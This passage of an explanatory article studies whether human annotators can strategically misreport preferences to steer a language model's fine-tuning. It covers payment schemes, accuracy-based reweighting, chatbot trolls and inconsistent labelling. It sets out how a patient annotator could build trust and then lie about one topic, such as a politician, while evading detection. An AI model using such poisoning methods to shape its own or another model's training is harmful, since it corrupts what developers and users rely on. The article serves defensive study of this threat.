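Honesty is best in both cases, and the jokes stop only if he really dislikes them enough. The median can't make this distinction.

Two people who lie together can avoid the charge. Suppose that Max has an ally, that each of them values jokes at −0.3, and that the total with the other four people is +0.2. If both report −1, the jokes stop. Neither pays, because the other's lie would have been enough to stop the jokes. The median of the six reports would have stayed at +0.2.

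Calculating the payments exactly also requires training one extra model for each group. Sun and colleagues suggest comparing the final model with versions saved during training, which needs no extra training but no longer strictly guarantees honesty. Alternatively, the developer can cut the extra training short. This keeps the guarantee, but the developer may owe money to some groups.

The scheme was tested on Llama-2 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. One simulated group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones, and in a second task the groups disagreed about summaries. A group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or reporting more extreme preferences than it held, but the scheme's payments always outweighed the gain. The experiment shows that such lies can shift a real model in a group's favour, but it had no human participants and covered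 only these two simple kinds of lie.

Charging suits paying customers better than hired annotators, who expect the developer to pay them. A developer could deduct the charges from annotators' wages, but to calculate the charges for 1,000 annotators, it would have to train or approximate 1,000 extra models. The scheme also relies on people valuing the model's behaviour in money, so a rich lobby has more influence than a poor one even when both are honest.

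### Giving more weight to accurate annotators

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence itself as the reward. In each round, annotators state the probability that one answer is better than another, and the developer averages these reports using a weight for each annotator. The developer later learns from customers which answer really was better. An annotator's weight is then multiplied by

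$$1-\alpha\cdot(\text{average squared error in this round}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how harshly the rule punishes errors. As with the forecasts in the Maharashtra payment rule, an honest probability gives the smallest expected squared error, so honesty preserves the most weight. Over $T$ rounds, the total error exceeds that of the best single annotator by at most the order of $\sqrt{T}$, so the average excess per round shrinks towards zero. If everyone's weight stays equal, it may never shrink.

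This argument assumes that annotators want as much weight as possible. Someone who wants to steer the model would instead build up weight, then give some of it up to influence the model. In a setting like one of Hao and Duan's simulations, with five annotators, 100 rounds and 50 prompts in each, $\alpha$ is about 0.12. Lying about one prompt in a round reduces the liar's weight by at most about 0.25 per cent. An annotator could therefore be honest about cooking and grammar for months and lie only about one politician.

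Whether the median works also depends on what annotators want. Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when everyone wants the result to be close to their own ideal. Hao and Duan's annotators want the developer to use their report, so under a median they try to guess what the others will report.

In a follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, Hao and Duan (2026) trained versions of GPT-2, a small and now very old language model, to judge whether a radio channel was busy. The labels came from five radio receivers of differing quality, and the reweighting rule produced better models than five alternatives. But radio receivers have no preferences about how the trained model behaves, so Hao and Duan had to simulate any strategic lying.

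The task also had a correct answer that the developer could check later. Hao and Duan acknowledge that such a check isn't possible in ordinary crowdsourcing, and no later measurement can show whether a joke was in good taste. Peer prediction, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses alongside these methods, works without this check, but the payment still has to exceed whatever the annotator gains by steering the model.

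### What real annotators have done

The nearest documented cases involve members of the public rather than hired annotators. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) notes that some users of public chatbots deliberately try to teach them bad behaviour. The same problem arose with BlenderBot 3, which Meta released in 2022 and planned to improve with user feedback. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) divides the chatbot's users into "helpers" and "trolls", and reports that giving less weight to users with a bad record worked better than judging each message separately.

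These trolls wanted to change how a model behaved, but mostly in crude ways that left a record of bad answers. *Learning to love diligent trolls* (2023) warns that comparing users with the crowd can fail when many trolls coordinate their answers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a check that doesn't depend on the crowd. The developer shows users answers from two models, one known to be better, and trusts users more if they tend to prefer the better model's answers. A user who lies about only one subject would probably pass this check too.

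Hao and Duan cite evidence that many workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, lie about their experience or background to qualify for better-paid tasks. This doesn't show that the same workers would distort their labels to influence a model.

Some users care how a model behaves. Fortune (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced in August 2025 that it would shut down GPT-4o, users protested and the company kept the model available to paying customers. OpenAI also said it would consider how many people used GPT-4o when deciding when to retire it, which gave the model's fans a reason to use it more. But they protested publicly, and Fortune doesn't report that anyone distorted ratings.

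Careless or inconsistent labels are much better documented than strategic ones. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often have no settled opinion and make one up on the spot. Removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistency can push results in one direction, as a deliberate campaign would, so a developer can't infer from lopsided labels that anyone meant to produce them.

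Researchers have modelled this threat, but none of these works documents a hired annotator who misreported preferences to steer a model. A successful case might be hard to detect, since Max needs to change only about one choice in eleven to stop the jokes.
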